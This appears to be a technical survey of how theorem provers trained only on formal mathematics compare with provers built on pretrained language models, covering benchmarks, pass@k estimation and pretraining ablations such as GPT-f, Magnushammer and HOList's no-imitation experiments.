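# The capability gap between theorem provers trained from scratch and provers built on language models

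## What the two kinds of prover are and how they are compared

An automated theorem prover is a computer program that searches for proofs of mathematical statements. Many recent provers use a neural network to guide the search, and they differ in what the network has learned from. Some networks learn only from formal mathematics (definitions, theorems and proofs in a language that a machine can check), or only from a few axioms and what the program proves from them. Others are language models that developers first train on large amounts of internet text or code, a stage called pretraining, and then on formal proofs. Provers built on language models are far stronger on general benchmarks. The size of their lead matters because some AI safety proposals call for a strong prover that has no information about the world. The lead is hard to measure because researchers use "from scratch" for quite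 different training methods, and because the same two test scores can look close or far apart depending on how one calculates the gap.

### How a network searches for a proof

A proof assistant is software, such as Lean, HOL Light, Isabelle or Metamath, in which people write statements and proofs formally and a machine checks them. The user enters a theorem as a goal and then applies tactics, commands that either close a goal or replace it with simpler goals. Bansal, Szegedy and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Reason in Large Theories without Imitation*, use a very small theorem to show how this goes in HOL Light: x + 0 = x for every natural number x. The first tactic applies the induction theorem, which is already in the library, and two new goals replace the old one:

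- 0 + 0 = 0
- if n + 0 = n, then (n + 1) + 0 = n + 1

A tactic for simple arithmetic closes each of them. No goals remain, so the proof is finished.

Nobody has to trust the tactics for this to work. HOL Light can create a theorem only through a core of about 400 lines of code, as explained in *HOList* (Bansal, Loos and colleagues, 2019), which turned HOL Light into a training environment for neural networks. Lean's kernel does the same job.

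The one real idea in that proof was to use induction, and a program has to find such ideas among many candidates. The HOList environment has only 41 tactics, but many of them take premises (theorems already in the library), and about 10,000 premises are available at a typical step. Choosing the useful ones is called premise selection. In Lean, a tactic is free text, so the number of possible moves is unlimited.

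The network narrows the search. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a fairly typical system, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof. Its network takes the text of the current goals and returns some promising tactics and an estimate of how many steps remain. A search program runs those tactics in Lean, discards the ones that fail, adds the resulting goals to a tree, and continues from the goals with the best estimates. When a tactic splits a goal into several, the search has to prove all of them.

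Every proof the search finds is also training data, since each step pairs a goal with a tactic that worked on it. The checker verifies each proof, so no human has to grade it. Developers can train the network on these proofs, search again with the improved network, and repeat, in a loop called expert iteration. Natural-language mathematics has no equally reliable grader. Hubert and colleagues point out that people who train models on informal reasoning have to compare final answers with known solutions or rely on grading systems they cannot fully trust.

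The loop needs a sound checker. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *NanoProof*, found that their prover had accepted invalid proofs of 12 problems because the interface between their program and Lean sometimes skipped the kernel's check. They fixed the interface and now recheck every finished proof in Lean itself.

It also needs some successes to begin with, which is a bigger obstacle for isolated provers. Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022), in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, write that a network with random weights would never produce a valid tactic, so they did not start their loop with one. This problem comes more from generating tactics as free text than from learning in general. Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, were able to start from random weights because their proof environment lists the legal moves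 at each step, and the network only has to rank them.

### Degrees of isolation

Training recipes form a scale, which runs here from the least human input to the most:

- Hand-written search only. A symbolic prover has no trained network at all. The "tidy baseline" of Zheng, Han and Polu (2021), in *MiniF2F*, goes through a fixed list of Lean tactics, tries each on an open goal, and repeats this on the goals that result, up to eight tactics deep.
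- Axioms and self-made problems. Minimo, the system of Poesia and colleagues, gets the axioms of propositional logic, arithmetic or group theory. It invents conjectures, tries to prove them, and trains on the results. The network is a "language model" in architecture only, since it has never processed any human text.
- Human theorem statements without human proofs. In their no-imitation experiments Bansal and colleagues took theorems from HOL Light's library, hid the proofs, and trained the network only on proofs that its own earlier versions had found.
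- Human formal proofs. DeepHOL, the prover in the HOList paper, first imitates the proofs that people wrote in HOL Light and then improves through its own attempts. Its input consists of formulas in a vocabulary of 1,254 symbols, with no English prose.
- Random starting weights, then mathematical text from the web. Kripner and Straka trained NanoProof on 10 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text about mathematics and code, and after that on about 258,000 proof steps from Mathlib, Lean's main library.
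- A general language model. Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *PutnamBench*, simply gave GPT-4 a few sample proofs and asked for more. Other groups train an existing model further on formal proofs.

A knowledge-isolated prover is trained only on formal material, with no natural-language text or general information about the world. Minimo, the no-imitation prover and DeepHOL meet this definition, but NanoProof does not.

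The phrase "from scratch" is used for systems at different points on this scale. *TacticZero* (2021) has it in its subtitle, and Poesia and colleagues describe that system as learning by reinforcement alone, though on problems that people wrote. Kripner and Straka also say that NanoProof reaches its score "training from scratch", meaning that they did not start from someone else's pretrained model. In the HOList paper, the phrase refers to the software. Every network has random weights at some point, so the label is not very informative without a description of the training that followed.

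This matters most for the systems that resemble AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered Go and chess without any human games. HyperTree Proof Search and AlphaProof both borrow its search and training loop, and NanoProof follows AlphaProof's design on a smaller scale. But all three learned from human mathematical writing before they found any proofs of their own, so they don't show what pure self-play can do in mathematics. Lample and colleagues first trained HyperTree Proof Search's network on about 6 billion tokens of mathematics papers, and report large gains from doing so. Hubert and colleagues trained AlphaProof's network on about 300 billion tokens of public code and mathematical text, going over them roughly 50 times, and then on some 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib. The three systems differ from provers built on a general model mostly in the amount of text they learned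 from. Qwen2.5, a family of open models that several provers start from, was pretrained on 18 trillion tokens, 1,800 times as many as NanoProof.

### How human knowledge gets in anyway

Even a network never trained on English gets a lot of help from people, some of it through the library. The no-imitation prover has no access to human proofs, but it may use every definition and theorem that comes earlier in HOL Light's library, in the order in which people proved them. People often state a lemma because the next theorem needs it, so a well-chosen lemma just before a theorem is a large part of that theorem's proof, even when the lemma's own proof is hidden.

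Tactics carry knowledge too. Zheng and colleagues applied the same method, OpenAI's GPT-f, to the same competition problems in two proof assistants. Lean has powerful tactics for arithmetic and inequalities, while Metamath has none and makes the prover spell out every substitution. With one attempt per problem, GPT-f solved 24.6% in Lean and 1.3% in Metamath. The training data differed somewhat, but they attribute most of the difference to the tactics. Their `tidy` baseline supports this explanation, since it solved 18.0% in Lean with no learning at all. For 23 of the 244 problems, one application of a single tactic was enough.

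In one of their examples, the task is to prove that ab ≤ 1 whenever a² + b² = 2. GPT-f's proof is one call to `nlinarith`, a tactic for nonlinear inequalities, with three hints, including (a − b)² ≥ 0. Expanding that square gives 2ab ≤ a² + b² = 2, which proves the claim. The network supplied the hints, and code written by people did the algebra. The tidy baseline has the same tactic but cannot invent hints, and it fails on this problem. So a score in Lean measures a network together with decades of other people's work on automation. Developers sometimes add to that work. AlphaProof's team, for example, wrote about 100 elementary theorems and several special-purpose tactics for their system.

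Somebody also has to choose the problems. Poesia and colleagues stress that the rules of logic do not determine which statements are worth proving, whereas the rules of Go fix the starting position. A collection of textbook theorems or contest problems gives a prover substantial help, because nearly all the statements are true, provable and graded in difficulty. Minimo avoids most of this help by generating its own problems, although people still chose its three sets of axioms.

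The newest route is autoformalization, the machine translation of mathematics from natural language into a formal language. AlphaProof's developers used a version of Gemini, Google's language model, to turn about 1 million problems in ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements, and AlphaProof practiced mostly on these. Gemini also wrote easier or related variants of hard problems for AlphaProof to train on. Bad translations do little harm, because a mistranslated problem is still a formal statement that the prover can try to prove or disprove. NanoProof practices on about 97,000 translated statements from a public collection.

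One could train a network, starting from random weights, only on such a collection. It would arguably count as knowledge-isolated because its training material would be purely formal, even though a model with broad knowledge of the world would have written that material. Isolation from facts about the world and independence from human mathematics are separate properties, and a prover can have a lot of one and very little of the other.

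### The benchmarks

Three benchmarks account for most of the usable comparisons.

miniF2F, by Zheng and colleagues, has 488 problems, split evenly into 244 for validation and 244 for testing. Its reputation is for Olympiad mathematics, but only 20 of the test problems come from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Another 60 come from two American school contests, 130 from a dataset of graded exercises in algebra and number theory, and 34 from course material and similar sources. Geometry and combinatorics are scarce because they were hard to formalize. If the original problem says "find all n such that", the formal version usually includes the answer, and the prover only has to show that it is right.

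The statements also contain mistakes. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) found discrepancies between the formal and informal versions of more than half of the problems. After they corrected these, the best accuracy of a full pipeline, which has to translate each problem before proving it, rose from 40% to 70%. AlphaProof's and NanoProof's scores are on a different corrected version. Small differences between papers' scores therefore deserve little weight. The top scores now differ only slightly, and *Ax-Prover* (2025) calls the benchmark saturated.

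HOList instead tests whether a prover can reprove theorems from HOL Light's library, such as the fundamental theorem of calculus. Its most used part has 16,623 theorems, with 10,214 for training, 3,225 for validation and 3,184 for testing. It suits isolated provers well because the training and test theorems come from the same library and use the same concepts. However, HOList scores cannot be compared with results from other proof assistants. Every proof assistant had its own test of this kind, and Zheng and colleagues built miniF2F partly to make results comparable.

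PutnamBench, the hardest of the three, takes its problems from the Putnam competition for North American undergraduates. The original release has 640 problems, all written in both Lean and Isabelle and 412 also in Coq, another proof assistant, for a total of 1,692 formal versions. The Lean set had grown to 660 by the time of *Ax-Prover*. About 60% of Putnam problems require an answer as well as a proof, and the benchmark stores the answer separately so that testers can choose whether to reveal it. In 2024, GPT-4 solved one of the 640 Lean problems, with ten attempts at each.

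Contest problems bias the comparison by an amount that is hard to estimate. Tsoukalas and colleagues searched the formal repositories and found no formal proofs of their problems, but they accept that a model may have learned from informal solutions. A knowledge-isolated prover cannot have done so, which means that part of any gap on miniF2F or PutnamBench could come from memory of published solutions rather than skill at proving.

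### What pass@k measures

Provers usually get several attempts. The score pass@k is the share of problems that a system solves when it has k attempts at each, where one success is enough. To estimate it for a single problem, one makes n attempts, with n at least k, and counts the c that succeed. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives the usual estimator:

$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

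The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn without replacement from the n all fail. Averaging over the problems gives the benchmark score.

The simpler formula 1 − (1 − p̂)^k, where p̂ is the observed success rate, gives too low a value on average. Suppose a prover has a 50% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, so that its true pass@2 is 0.75, and it makes two attempts. The simpler formula gives 0, 0.75 or 1, depending on whether none, one or both succeed, and these average to 0.625 when weighted by their probabilities. The estimator above gives 0, 1 or 1 in the same three cases, which averages to exactly 0.75.

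Applying the simple formula to a whole benchmark produces a much larger error in the other direction. GPT-f proved 24.6% of the problems with one attempt, so the formula predicts about 90% with eight, but the measured figure was 29.2%. Problems differ in difficulty, and extra attempts mostly go to problems the prover cannot solve at all.

What counts as one attempt in pass@k also varies between systems. For a system that writes out a whole proof at once, an attempt is one piece of text, while for GPT-f on miniF2F it was a search that could expand 128 goals and try 16 tactics on each, or up to 2,048 tactics. *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of the field by Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), concludes that search budgets of this kind generally cannot be converted into a common pass@k. Some papers also report a cumulative rate, which counts every problem solved at any time during training.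 HyperTree Proof Search has a cumulative rate of 58.6% on the validation problems, but it had practiced on those, so comparisons should use only its 41.0% at pass@64 on the test problems.

### Three ways to express a gap

The simplest measure is the difference in percentage points. GPT-f's 24.6% is 6.6 points above the tidy baseline's 18.0%, or about 16 problems out of 244. This measure is easy to read and does not exaggerate the gap, but it makes differences near the top of a benchmark look small. In the survey's table of miniF2F results, Delta-Prover, which runs on Gemini, has 95.9% and ByteDance's Seed-Prover has 99.6%. The gap is only 3.7 points, but Delta-Prover left ten problems unsolved and Seed-Prover left one.

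The gap between two provers can be expressed as the ratio of their odds. The odds of a score p are p/(1 − p), the number of solved problems for each unsolved one. GPT-f's odds are about 1.5 times those of the tidy baseline, while Seed-Prover's are about 10 times Delta-Prover's. Odds treat low and high scores symmetrically and suit comparisons between an easy benchmark and a hard one. Near 0% or 100%, however, a single problem can change them a lot. A second unsolved problem would have halved Seed-Prover's odds. If either score is exactly 0% or 100%, the ratio gives no usable measure of the gap.

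Years of delay measure how long ago provers built on language models first reached the score that the other kind of prover has now. NanoProof can serve as an example, although it is not knowledge-isolated. It reached 50.8% on miniF2F in October 2026. InternLM2-StepProver, which is built on a 7-billion-parameter language model, had 54.5% in July 2024, so the delay is at least two years and three months. The measure works across benchmarks with quite different scales, and it makes a gap easy to picture.

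Delay also reflects both how hard an approach is and how many people have tried it. Two people at a university built NanoProof on a modest computing budget, and a larger effort might have reached the same result sooner. And when the leading provers' scores rise quickly, a very large gap in points can amount to a delay of only a few months.

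## Experiments that train the same prover with and without pretraining

NanoProof and InternLM2-StepProver differ in network size, search method and computing budget as well as in pretraining, so comparing their scores doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. Researchers can isolate it with an ablation, in which they remove one component, retrain the system with everything else unchanged, and measure how much worse it performs. Several groups ran ablations of pretraining between 2020 and 2023. Pretraining on web text and mathematical text helped every time, but the benefit ranged from under 1 to 22 percentage points. Much of that spread comes from differences in network size and the amount of formal training data.

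### GPT-f from four starting points

The cleanest early test came from OpenAI's *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (Polu and Sutskever, 2020), which introduced GPT-f, the method that Zheng and colleagues later applied to miniF2F. The original version works in Metamath, where every proof step has the same form. The prover picks a theorem from the library, replaces its variables with expressions so that its conclusion matches the goal, and takes on the theorem's hypotheses as new goals. For example, the goal might be 3 + 2 = 5 and the chosen theorem might be that A = B and B = C imply A = C. Matching the conclusion to the goal determines that A is 3 + 2 and C is 5, but it leaves B open. The library's own proof uses 4 + 1. Polu and Sutskever considered inventing such expressions a major weakness of existing provers and hoped that language models would be better at it.

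The training data came from Metamath's main library, which has about 38,000 theorems and 3 million proof steps. About 1,000 theorems were held back for validation and another 1,000 for a final test. The training data also included 400 machine-generated proofs in arithmetic and algebra, about 1% of the total. The network receives a goal as text and learns to write the next proof step, including the full statement of the theorem that the step applies.

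During a search, the program samples 32 candidate steps for each goal. It always continues from the goal whose preceding steps have the highest combined probability, according to the network. One attempt covers 128 goals, and each theorem gets four attempts, so the program can try up to 16,384 steps per theorem. Polu and Sutskever kept these settings fixed when comparing networks.

The networks had four different starting points. Some began with random weights. Others began with 260 billion tokens of CommonCrawl, a public archive of web pages. A third group had CommonCrawl and then 16 billion tokens of program code from GitHub. The last had CommonCrawl and then 16 billion tokens of a mixture called WebMath, made up in equal parts of GitHub code, mathematics papers, and questions and answers from the website Math StackExchange. All of them then trained on the same formal proofs. These are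 the shares of the validation theorems that they proved:

| Text before the formal proofs | 160 million parameters | 700 million parameters | Gain from the larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 28.96% | 31.58% | 2.6 points |
| CommonCrawl | 32.34% | 39.61% | 7.3 points |
| CommonCrawl, then GitHub | 33.61% | 41.55% | 7.9 points |
| CommonCrawl, then WebMath | 34.79% | 42.56% | 7.8 points |

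The networks in the first row are knowledge-isolated. Their results were respectable for their time, since the best earlier prover for this library, MetaGen-IL, had reached 21.16%.

Pretraining on CommonCrawl and WebMath added 5.8 percentage points to the smaller network's score and 11.0 to the larger network's. The odds ratio between pretrained and unpretrained networks also rose with size, from 1.3 to 1.6. Moving to the larger network added 2.6 points without pretraining and 7.8 with it. However, a pretrained network with 1.5 billion parameters scored 42.39%, no better than the one with 700 million.

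With 1,000 theorems, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 2 points, assuming the scores are independent. Chance is therefore very unlikely to explain the 11-point gap and unlikely to explain the 5.8-point gap. The growth from 5.8 to 11 points is less certain, though a later experiment in Isabelle found the same pattern.

The networks differed much less in perplexity than in proof rate. On the steps of the validation proofs, the larger network had a perplexity of 1.040 with random starting weights and 1.024 after pretraining on WebMath. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that the network gives to each correct next token, so a perfect score is 1. But a Metamath step often runs to hundreds of tokens, and small errors compound. For a step of 100 tokens, these perplexities imply that the network gives the library's exact step a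 probability of about 2% without pretraining and about 9% with it.

### Was it the text or the computing?

The pretrained networks also had more training. The 700-million-parameter network processed 276 billion tokens of text and then about 15 billion tokens of formal proofs, whereas the random-start network processed 18 billion tokens. For networks of equal size, that means the pretrained one used about 16 times as much compute. The random-start network might have caught up if it had been given the same amount.

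Longer training on the same data would not have improved the random-start network. The formal dataset contains only about 1 billion tokens, and the network had already gone over it about 18 times. Polu and Sutskever allowed each run up to 32 billion tokens and kept the version with the lowest error on held-out theorems. Past that point a network overfits, getting better at reproducing the training proofs and worse at predicting new ones, so the random-start runs left almost half of their allowance unused. Using more than four times as many parameters added only 2.6 points. The small pretrained network beat the large random-start one by 3 points, though it took roughly four times as much compute to train.

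The remaining way to close the gap is more search. Polu and Sutskever's final 700-million-parameter prover went from 47.3% to 56.5% when they raised the number of attempts from 4 to 32. If the random-start network improved at the same rate, it would need rather more than eight times the search to make up 11 points. It would have to repeat that extra search for every new theorem, whereas pretraining is done only once.

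The experiment compares a network that had a large supply of fresh text with one that had run out of data. This fairly reflects the situation in 2020, when the only large source of formal proofs was what people had written by hand. It does not show that formal training will always be limited in this way, because a prover can generate more data itself.

Polu and Sutskever trained GPT-f on proofs it had found itself, but only with networks already pretrained on WebMath. They ran two rounds of expert iteration on its training theorems and also taught the network to predict which goals it could prove. The smaller network improved from 34.8% to 40.7%, about as much as it had gained from pretraining. The larger one improved from 42.6% to 47.2%, less than half its gain from pretraining. Since they did not try this with a randomly initialized network, it is unclear whether self-generated proofs would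 replace pretraining or only add to it. Expert iteration also took a lot of compute, about 20,000 GPU-hours for each round of searching, and it produced new proofs of existing theorems but no new theorems.

New training data has to be varied to be useful. The 400 machine-made proofs raised the larger pretrained network's success rate on nine-digit addition from 12% to 76%. They did not help on the library's theorems for the small randomly initialized network, which scored 29.22% without them and 28.96% with them. Performance fell when Polu and Sutskever increased the machine-made share to 5% of the data.

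### More formal data narrows the gap

Researchers can also get more training data from proofs that people have already written. Han, Rute and colleagues (2021), in *Proof Artifact Co-Training for Theorem Proving with Language Models*, brought GPT-f to Lean, where data was even scarcer. When Lean accepts a proof, it stores a proof term, a far more detailed record of the inferences behind each tactic. Han and colleagues turned these terms into nine kinds of training tasks, such as filling in a missing part of a proof term, predicting the next lemma, and guessing a theorem's name from its statement.

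Han and colleagues' 837-million-parameter network, pretrained on WebMath, proved 32.2% of 3,071 test theorems after training on human tactics alone and 48.4% after training on the tactics and all nine exercises. The exercises delayed overfitting, since the network's validation error stopped falling after about 1 billion tokens on tactics alone but kept falling for 71 billion with the exercises. When Han and colleagues instead tried dropout, a standard protection against overfitting that switches off random parts of the network during training, the network proved only 33.6%.

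Their ablation of pretraining is less clean than Polu and Sutskever's. The networks without WebMath started from a model pretrained on the same English text as GPT-3, OpenAI's general language model of 2020, rather than from random weights. The comparison therefore measures what mathematical text and code add to pretraining on general text. For the one pair with published proof rates, which trained on tactics and seven of the exercises, the rate was 46.0% with WebMath and 40.4% without it, a difference of 5.6 points.

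For the other pairs, Han and colleagues give only the error in predicting tactics. Without exercises, leaving out WebMath raised this error from 1.02 to 1.59. With exercises, the increase was between 0.09 and 0.26, depending on the combination, so the additional formal training made up for more than half of the effect of leaving out the mathematical text. Prediction error is only a rough guide to how many theorems a network can prove. The network with English pretraining and seven exercises had the same error, 1.02, as the network with WebMath and no exercises, but proved 40.4% of the theorems against 32.2%. In that comparison, extra training on the formal proofs helped more than adding mathematical text.

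A later experiment in Isabelle did include random starting weights and also varied the amount of formal data. Mikuła, Tworkowski and colleagues (2023), in *Magnushammer*, trained a network for premise selection. It ranks the 30,000 to 50,000 premises that are typically available, and a program then calls a fixed list of tactics with the top 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024 of them. The theorem counts as proved if one of these calls finishes the proof. Pretraining consisted of about 65 billion tokens of GitHub code and scientific papers. The following scores are for a network of 38 million parameters on 1,000 theorems from the Archive of Formal Proofs, a large public collection:

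| Formal training examples | Pretrained | Random weights | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 4,000 | 39.2% | 16.8% | 22.4 points |
| About 44,000 | 47.7% | 29.0% | 18.7 points |
| About 440,000 | 53.2% | 48.5% | 4.7 points |
| 4.4 million | 56.3% | 53.0% | 3.3 points |

The table shows that the random-start network trained on 440,000 examples did about as well as the pretrained one trained on 44,000, and with 4.4 million examples it matched the pretrained one trained on 440,000. In this range, pretraining helped about as much as a tenfold increase in formal data. With only 4,000 examples, the pretrained network beat the random-start one trained on 44,000, so pretraining helped even more there.

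The amount of formal data needed to make up for a lack of pretraining matters because machines can supply much of that data. Of the 4.4 million examples, 3.3 million came from proofs found by Sledgehammer, Isabelle's standard automation tool, which passes goals to symbolic provers. Producing them took 150,000 hours of processor time. With all of this data, a network that had never trained on ordinary text proved 53.0% of the theorems, while Sledgehammer proved 38.3%.

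A few million more examples would not necessarily have shrunk the 11-point gap in GPT-f to 3 points. GPT-f already had 3 million proof steps, and Mikuła and colleagues used much smaller networks on an easier task, choosing from a list of premises instead of writing out a whole step. As in GPT-f, pretraining helped larger networks more, adding only 0.8 points at 19 million parameters but 3 to 4 at 38 million. The random-start networks stayed between 52% and 53% from 19 million parameters to 44 million, while a pretrained network with 86 million reached 57.0%. In both experiments, a shortage of formal data kept the random-start networks from making use of more parameters, which probably explains why the gap was wider for larger networks.

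### Pretraining on symbols that mean nothing

Pretraining on text about other things may help a network prove theorems by teaching it rather shallow skills, such as matching brackets, copying an expression exactly, or keeping track of which symbol stands for what. It may instead teach the network mathematics, such as which facts go together and which trick suits which kind of problem. The difference matters a great deal for isolated provers, because if the benefit is mostly shallow, they can get it from artificial data that contains no information about the world.

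Wu, Rabe and colleagues (2021) tested the first possibility directly in *LIME*. They generated random strings such as A \* A + B = C, each with a substitution (A becomes a, B becomes b, C becomes d + e) and the result of applying it, a \* a + b = d + e. The network was given two of the three and had to produce the third. The symbols changed from one example to the next, and nothing in the strings was true or false. Pretraining took two hours on a single graphics processor.

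Pretraining with LIME had a surprisingly large effect on some tasks. A network with random starting weights predicted a missing intermediate statement in an Isabelle proof exactly right 20.4% of the time, compared with 26.9% after LIME. Accuracy at predicting Lean lemmas that were absent from the training data rose from 15.8% to 29.8%. Pretraining on English–German translation took 40 times as much computation and lowered the Isabelle score to 17.2%, so natural language apparently doesn't help in itself, at least in the form of translation.

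These figures measure exact predictions, not finished proofs, and the gains varied a lot. In Metamath, the case closest to GPT-f, accuracy rose only from 67.7% to 69.9% at best. This casts some doubt on the shallow explanation. Metamath proofs consist almost entirely of substitution, and a network that trains on more than a million such steps has plenty of opportunity to learn it without LIME. If GPT-f's networks had also learned substitution thoroughly from the formal data, the 11 points they gained from web text and WebMath must have come largely from something else.

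Outside theorem proving, Wu, Li and Liang (2022), in *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks*, measured what share of the benefit of natural text an artificial task can recover. The share is

$$\frac{\text{score with the artificial task} - \text{score with random weights}}{\text{score with natural text} - \text{score with random weights}}$$

Averaged over six tasks, including summarization, reading comprehension and code translation, pretraining on LIME recovered 67% of the benefit of pretraining on real data. Pretraining on a task that involves almost no reasoning, deleting repeated symbols from a random sequence, recovered 65%. Starting from random weights recovered 39% when the weights in each part of the network were drawn with the same mean and spread as in a network pretrained on an artificial task. Some of what looks like transferred skill is therefore only a better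 starting point for training.

However, LIME recovered only 43% of the benefit on translating Java into C# and 49% on predicting the ingredients of a chemical reaction, the two tasks that involve no natural language. If proving resembles these tasks, natural text provides much that artificial strings do not. All of this work used a small network of 60 million parameters, and GPT-f's results suggest that larger networks benefit more from real text.

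### The evidence for mathematical content

Polu and Sutskever conceded that most of the features GPT-f acquired from text might be shallow. They thought some were "more elaborate", because WebMath gave better results than GitHub code alone. But the difference was 1.2 points for the small network and 1.0 for the large one, or about ten theorems each, which is well within the noise. General web text accounted for 8.0 of the 11.0 points at the larger size, before any concentrated mathematics. This seems to favor the shallow explanation but does not settle the matter, because the web text came from CommonCrawl, which made up 94% of the pretraining tokens and contains many pages about mathematics.

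The pretraining comparison for HyperTree Proof Search suggests more clearly that the content of the pretraining text matters. Lample and colleagues pretrained on the source files of mathematics papers, masking stretches of text for the network to restore. These papers alone worked better than mixtures that also contained GitHub code, Math StackExchange or CommonCrawl. If the network needed only practice with brackets and symbols, code should have done about as well. However, they give no figures, and their result seems to conflict with GPT-f, whose best pretraining was a mixture of this kind. The two results agree only that mathematical text helps. The strongest numerical evidence for this is the 5.6-point gain in Han and colleagues' experiment, but WebMath was one-third code and was added to the English pretraining, so part of the gain may be due to the additional training.

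Mikuła and colleagues also tried premise selection in Isabelle with a general text model from OpenAI that they had not trained on Isabelle proofs. Using its rankings, they proved 36.1% of the theorems, against 30.6% and 31.8% with two methods that only compare words. The general model had evidently learned something about which mathematical facts are related. But a small network trained from random weights on 4.4 million formal examples reached 53.0%, so the general model's knowledge of mathematics was a poor substitute for formal training.

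### Newer experiments

Work on artificial pretraining supports part of the shallow explanation, although it tests transfer in the opposite direction, from formal data to language. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1 billion parameters first on artificial formal languages and then on ordinary text. It matched a normally trained model with a third fewer tokens. They also found that attention heads (the parts of the network that relate one position in a text to another) formed on the artificial languages were still crucial for handling English grammar.

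Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, used material much closer to theorem proving. They generated random derivations from 247 rules of logic, trained a network with 254 million parameters on 2.5 billion tokens of them, discarded everything tied to the logical vocabulary, and continued with about 100 billion tokens of web text. The network averaged 87.4% on 17 language tasks, compared with 77.3% for one that had skipped the logic and 80.3% for one that had started with bracket languages. Its ability to predict web text improved by only 1%. The richer structure of the derivations seems to have mattered, in addition to the initial training itself. Meaningless derivations can presumably help a prover as well as reading comprehension, but Cheng and colleagues did not test a prover.

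NanoProof, the newest small prover, does not show how much pretraining helps with proving, because Kripner and Straka trained every version on the same web text first. They list the lack of proper ablations among their limitations. They tried adding 64 million tokens of Lean code between the web text and the formal proofs, and saw no improvement. Unfamiliarity with Lean's syntax was therefore probably not limiting the network by that stage, though 64 million tokens is a small amount.

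The 2020 and 2021 figures are better evidence that pretraining helps than of how much it helps now. Polu and Sutskever's largest network had 1.5 billion parameters and was pretrained on 276 billion tokens of text. Qwen2.5 was pretrained on 18 trillion tokens, 65 times as many, and its developers chose them far more carefully than web pages were chosen in 2020. If the gain from pretraining keeps growing with network size, as it did in both GPT-f and Magnushammer, it should be larger for current models. But provers now also have much more formal data to train on, which reduces the gain.

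Both explanations are probably right, each for a different part of the benefit of pretraining. Generic skills with symbols account for much of the gain when formal data is scarce. A prover without language pretraining can still learn these skills from artificial strings or from more formal proofs. The rest of the gain depends on mathematical content and looks harder to replace, but none of these experiments cleanly separates it from the effect of more training.

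These ablations may also understate the benefit of pretraining, because nearly all of them draw their test theorems at random from the library that supplies the training proofs. A network can then learn the relevant mathematics from neighboring theorems, so it has less need for pretraining. Han and colleagues reduced this help by testing on 2,807 theorems that people added to Lean's library after the training data was collected. Many of these were trivial. The tidy baseline, which has no network, proved 21.8% of them, compared with 9.9% of the original test set. Their best network nevertheless fell from 48.4% to 37.1%. They had no randomly initialized network to test on the new theorems, but such a network would have had only the old library to draw on. Contest problems resemble textbook exercises more than library lemmas, so on them the lack of pretraining probably hurts a prover more than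 these ablations suggest.

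## Learning without human proofs on HOList

In most of the experiments above, even the networks that started from random weights learned from human proofs. Bansal and colleagues trained a prover without such proofs in their no-imitation experiments on HOList. It proved 56.3% of the validation theorems, compared with 59.9% for the same system trained with human proofs. Human proofs therefore added surprisingly little, as long as the prover had another way to discover which earlier theorems are useful. Both systems are knowledge-isolated, so the 3.6-point difference does not measure how far isolated provers trail those built on language models. Nobody appears to have published a HOList score for a prover built on a language model.

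### The training loop

Bansal and colleagues trained on HOList's 10,214 training theorems and tested on its 3,225 validation theorems, which come from areas such as topology, measure theory, and real and complex analysis.

They used a network from *Graph Representations for Higher-Order Logic and Theorem Proving* (Paliwal, Loos and colleagues, 2019). The network represents each formula as a graph that links every operation to its arguments and has a single node for an expression that occurs several times. It scores the 41 tactics for the current goal, then scores every available premise against that goal. A tactic that needs premises gets the highest-scoring ones. The search is breadth-first, meaning that the program works on all the open goals before moving on to the goals that result from them.

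The network starts with random weights. Up to 2,000 copies of the prover try to prove the training theorems while the network learns from the proofs they find. A full run takes more than 25 years of processor time.

Choosing premises is the main obstacle to learning without human proofs. An untrained network ranks premises more or less at random, and it selects 24 at a time while collecting its first proofs. If 10,000 are available, a particular premise has about a 0.24% chance of being selected. Most attempts fail, and the network learns nothing from them.

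Bansal and colleagues therefore added a second list of premises, chosen by a standard method from document search called tf-idf. It favors earlier theorems that share rare symbols with the goal. Each formula P becomes a vector with one entry for each symbol i:

$$r(P)_i = \begin{cases} \log(N/n_i) & \text{if } i \text{ occurs in } P \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here N is the number of theorems and n_i is the number that contain the symbol. A symbol found in every theorem counts for nothing, since log 1 = 0, while one found in 10 theorems out of 10,000 counts for about 6.9. The similarity of a goal G and a premise P is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

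$$s(G,P) = \frac{r(G) \cdot r(P)}{\|r(G)\| \, \|r(P)\|}$$

During training, at least half of the premises in each attempt come from this list and the rest from the network's ranking. The program also ignores each symbol of the goal with 10% probability, so repeated attempts at a theorem try different premises.

The similarity score is crude. Its top 16 suggestions contained only 15% of the premises people had used in their proofs. That is still nearly a hundred times better than chance, since 16 premises drawn at random from 10,000 would contain 0.16% of them.

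The prover can make many wrong guesses about which premises to use because its most common tactics tolerate irrelevant ones. Bansal and colleagues took working steps from human proofs and added random premises to them. MESON, a tactic for first-order logic, still succeeded 87% of the time with eight extra premises, but only 6% with 32. Rewriting tactics, which use equations to replace one expression with another, still gave the same result 73% of the time with 32 extra premises.

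A successful proof tends to include premises it did not need, so the program prunes these before training. It removes one premise at a time, reruns the step, and leaves the premise out if the result is unchanged. The network learns to rank the remaining premises above the discarded ones. Without pruning, it would also learn to recommend theorems that merely look like the goal.

### Scores with and without human proofs

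The final score below is for the last version of the network. The cumulative score counts every validation theorem that any version proved during training.

| What the network learned from | Final score | Cumulative score |
|---|---|---|
| Human proofs only | 49.95% | – |
| Human proofs and its own, with exploration | 59.9% | 69.1% |
| Human proofs and its own, without exploration | 59.5% | 68.2% |
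| Its own proofs only, with exploration | 56.3% | 64.2% |
| Its own proofs only, without exploration | 7.0% | 7.3% |

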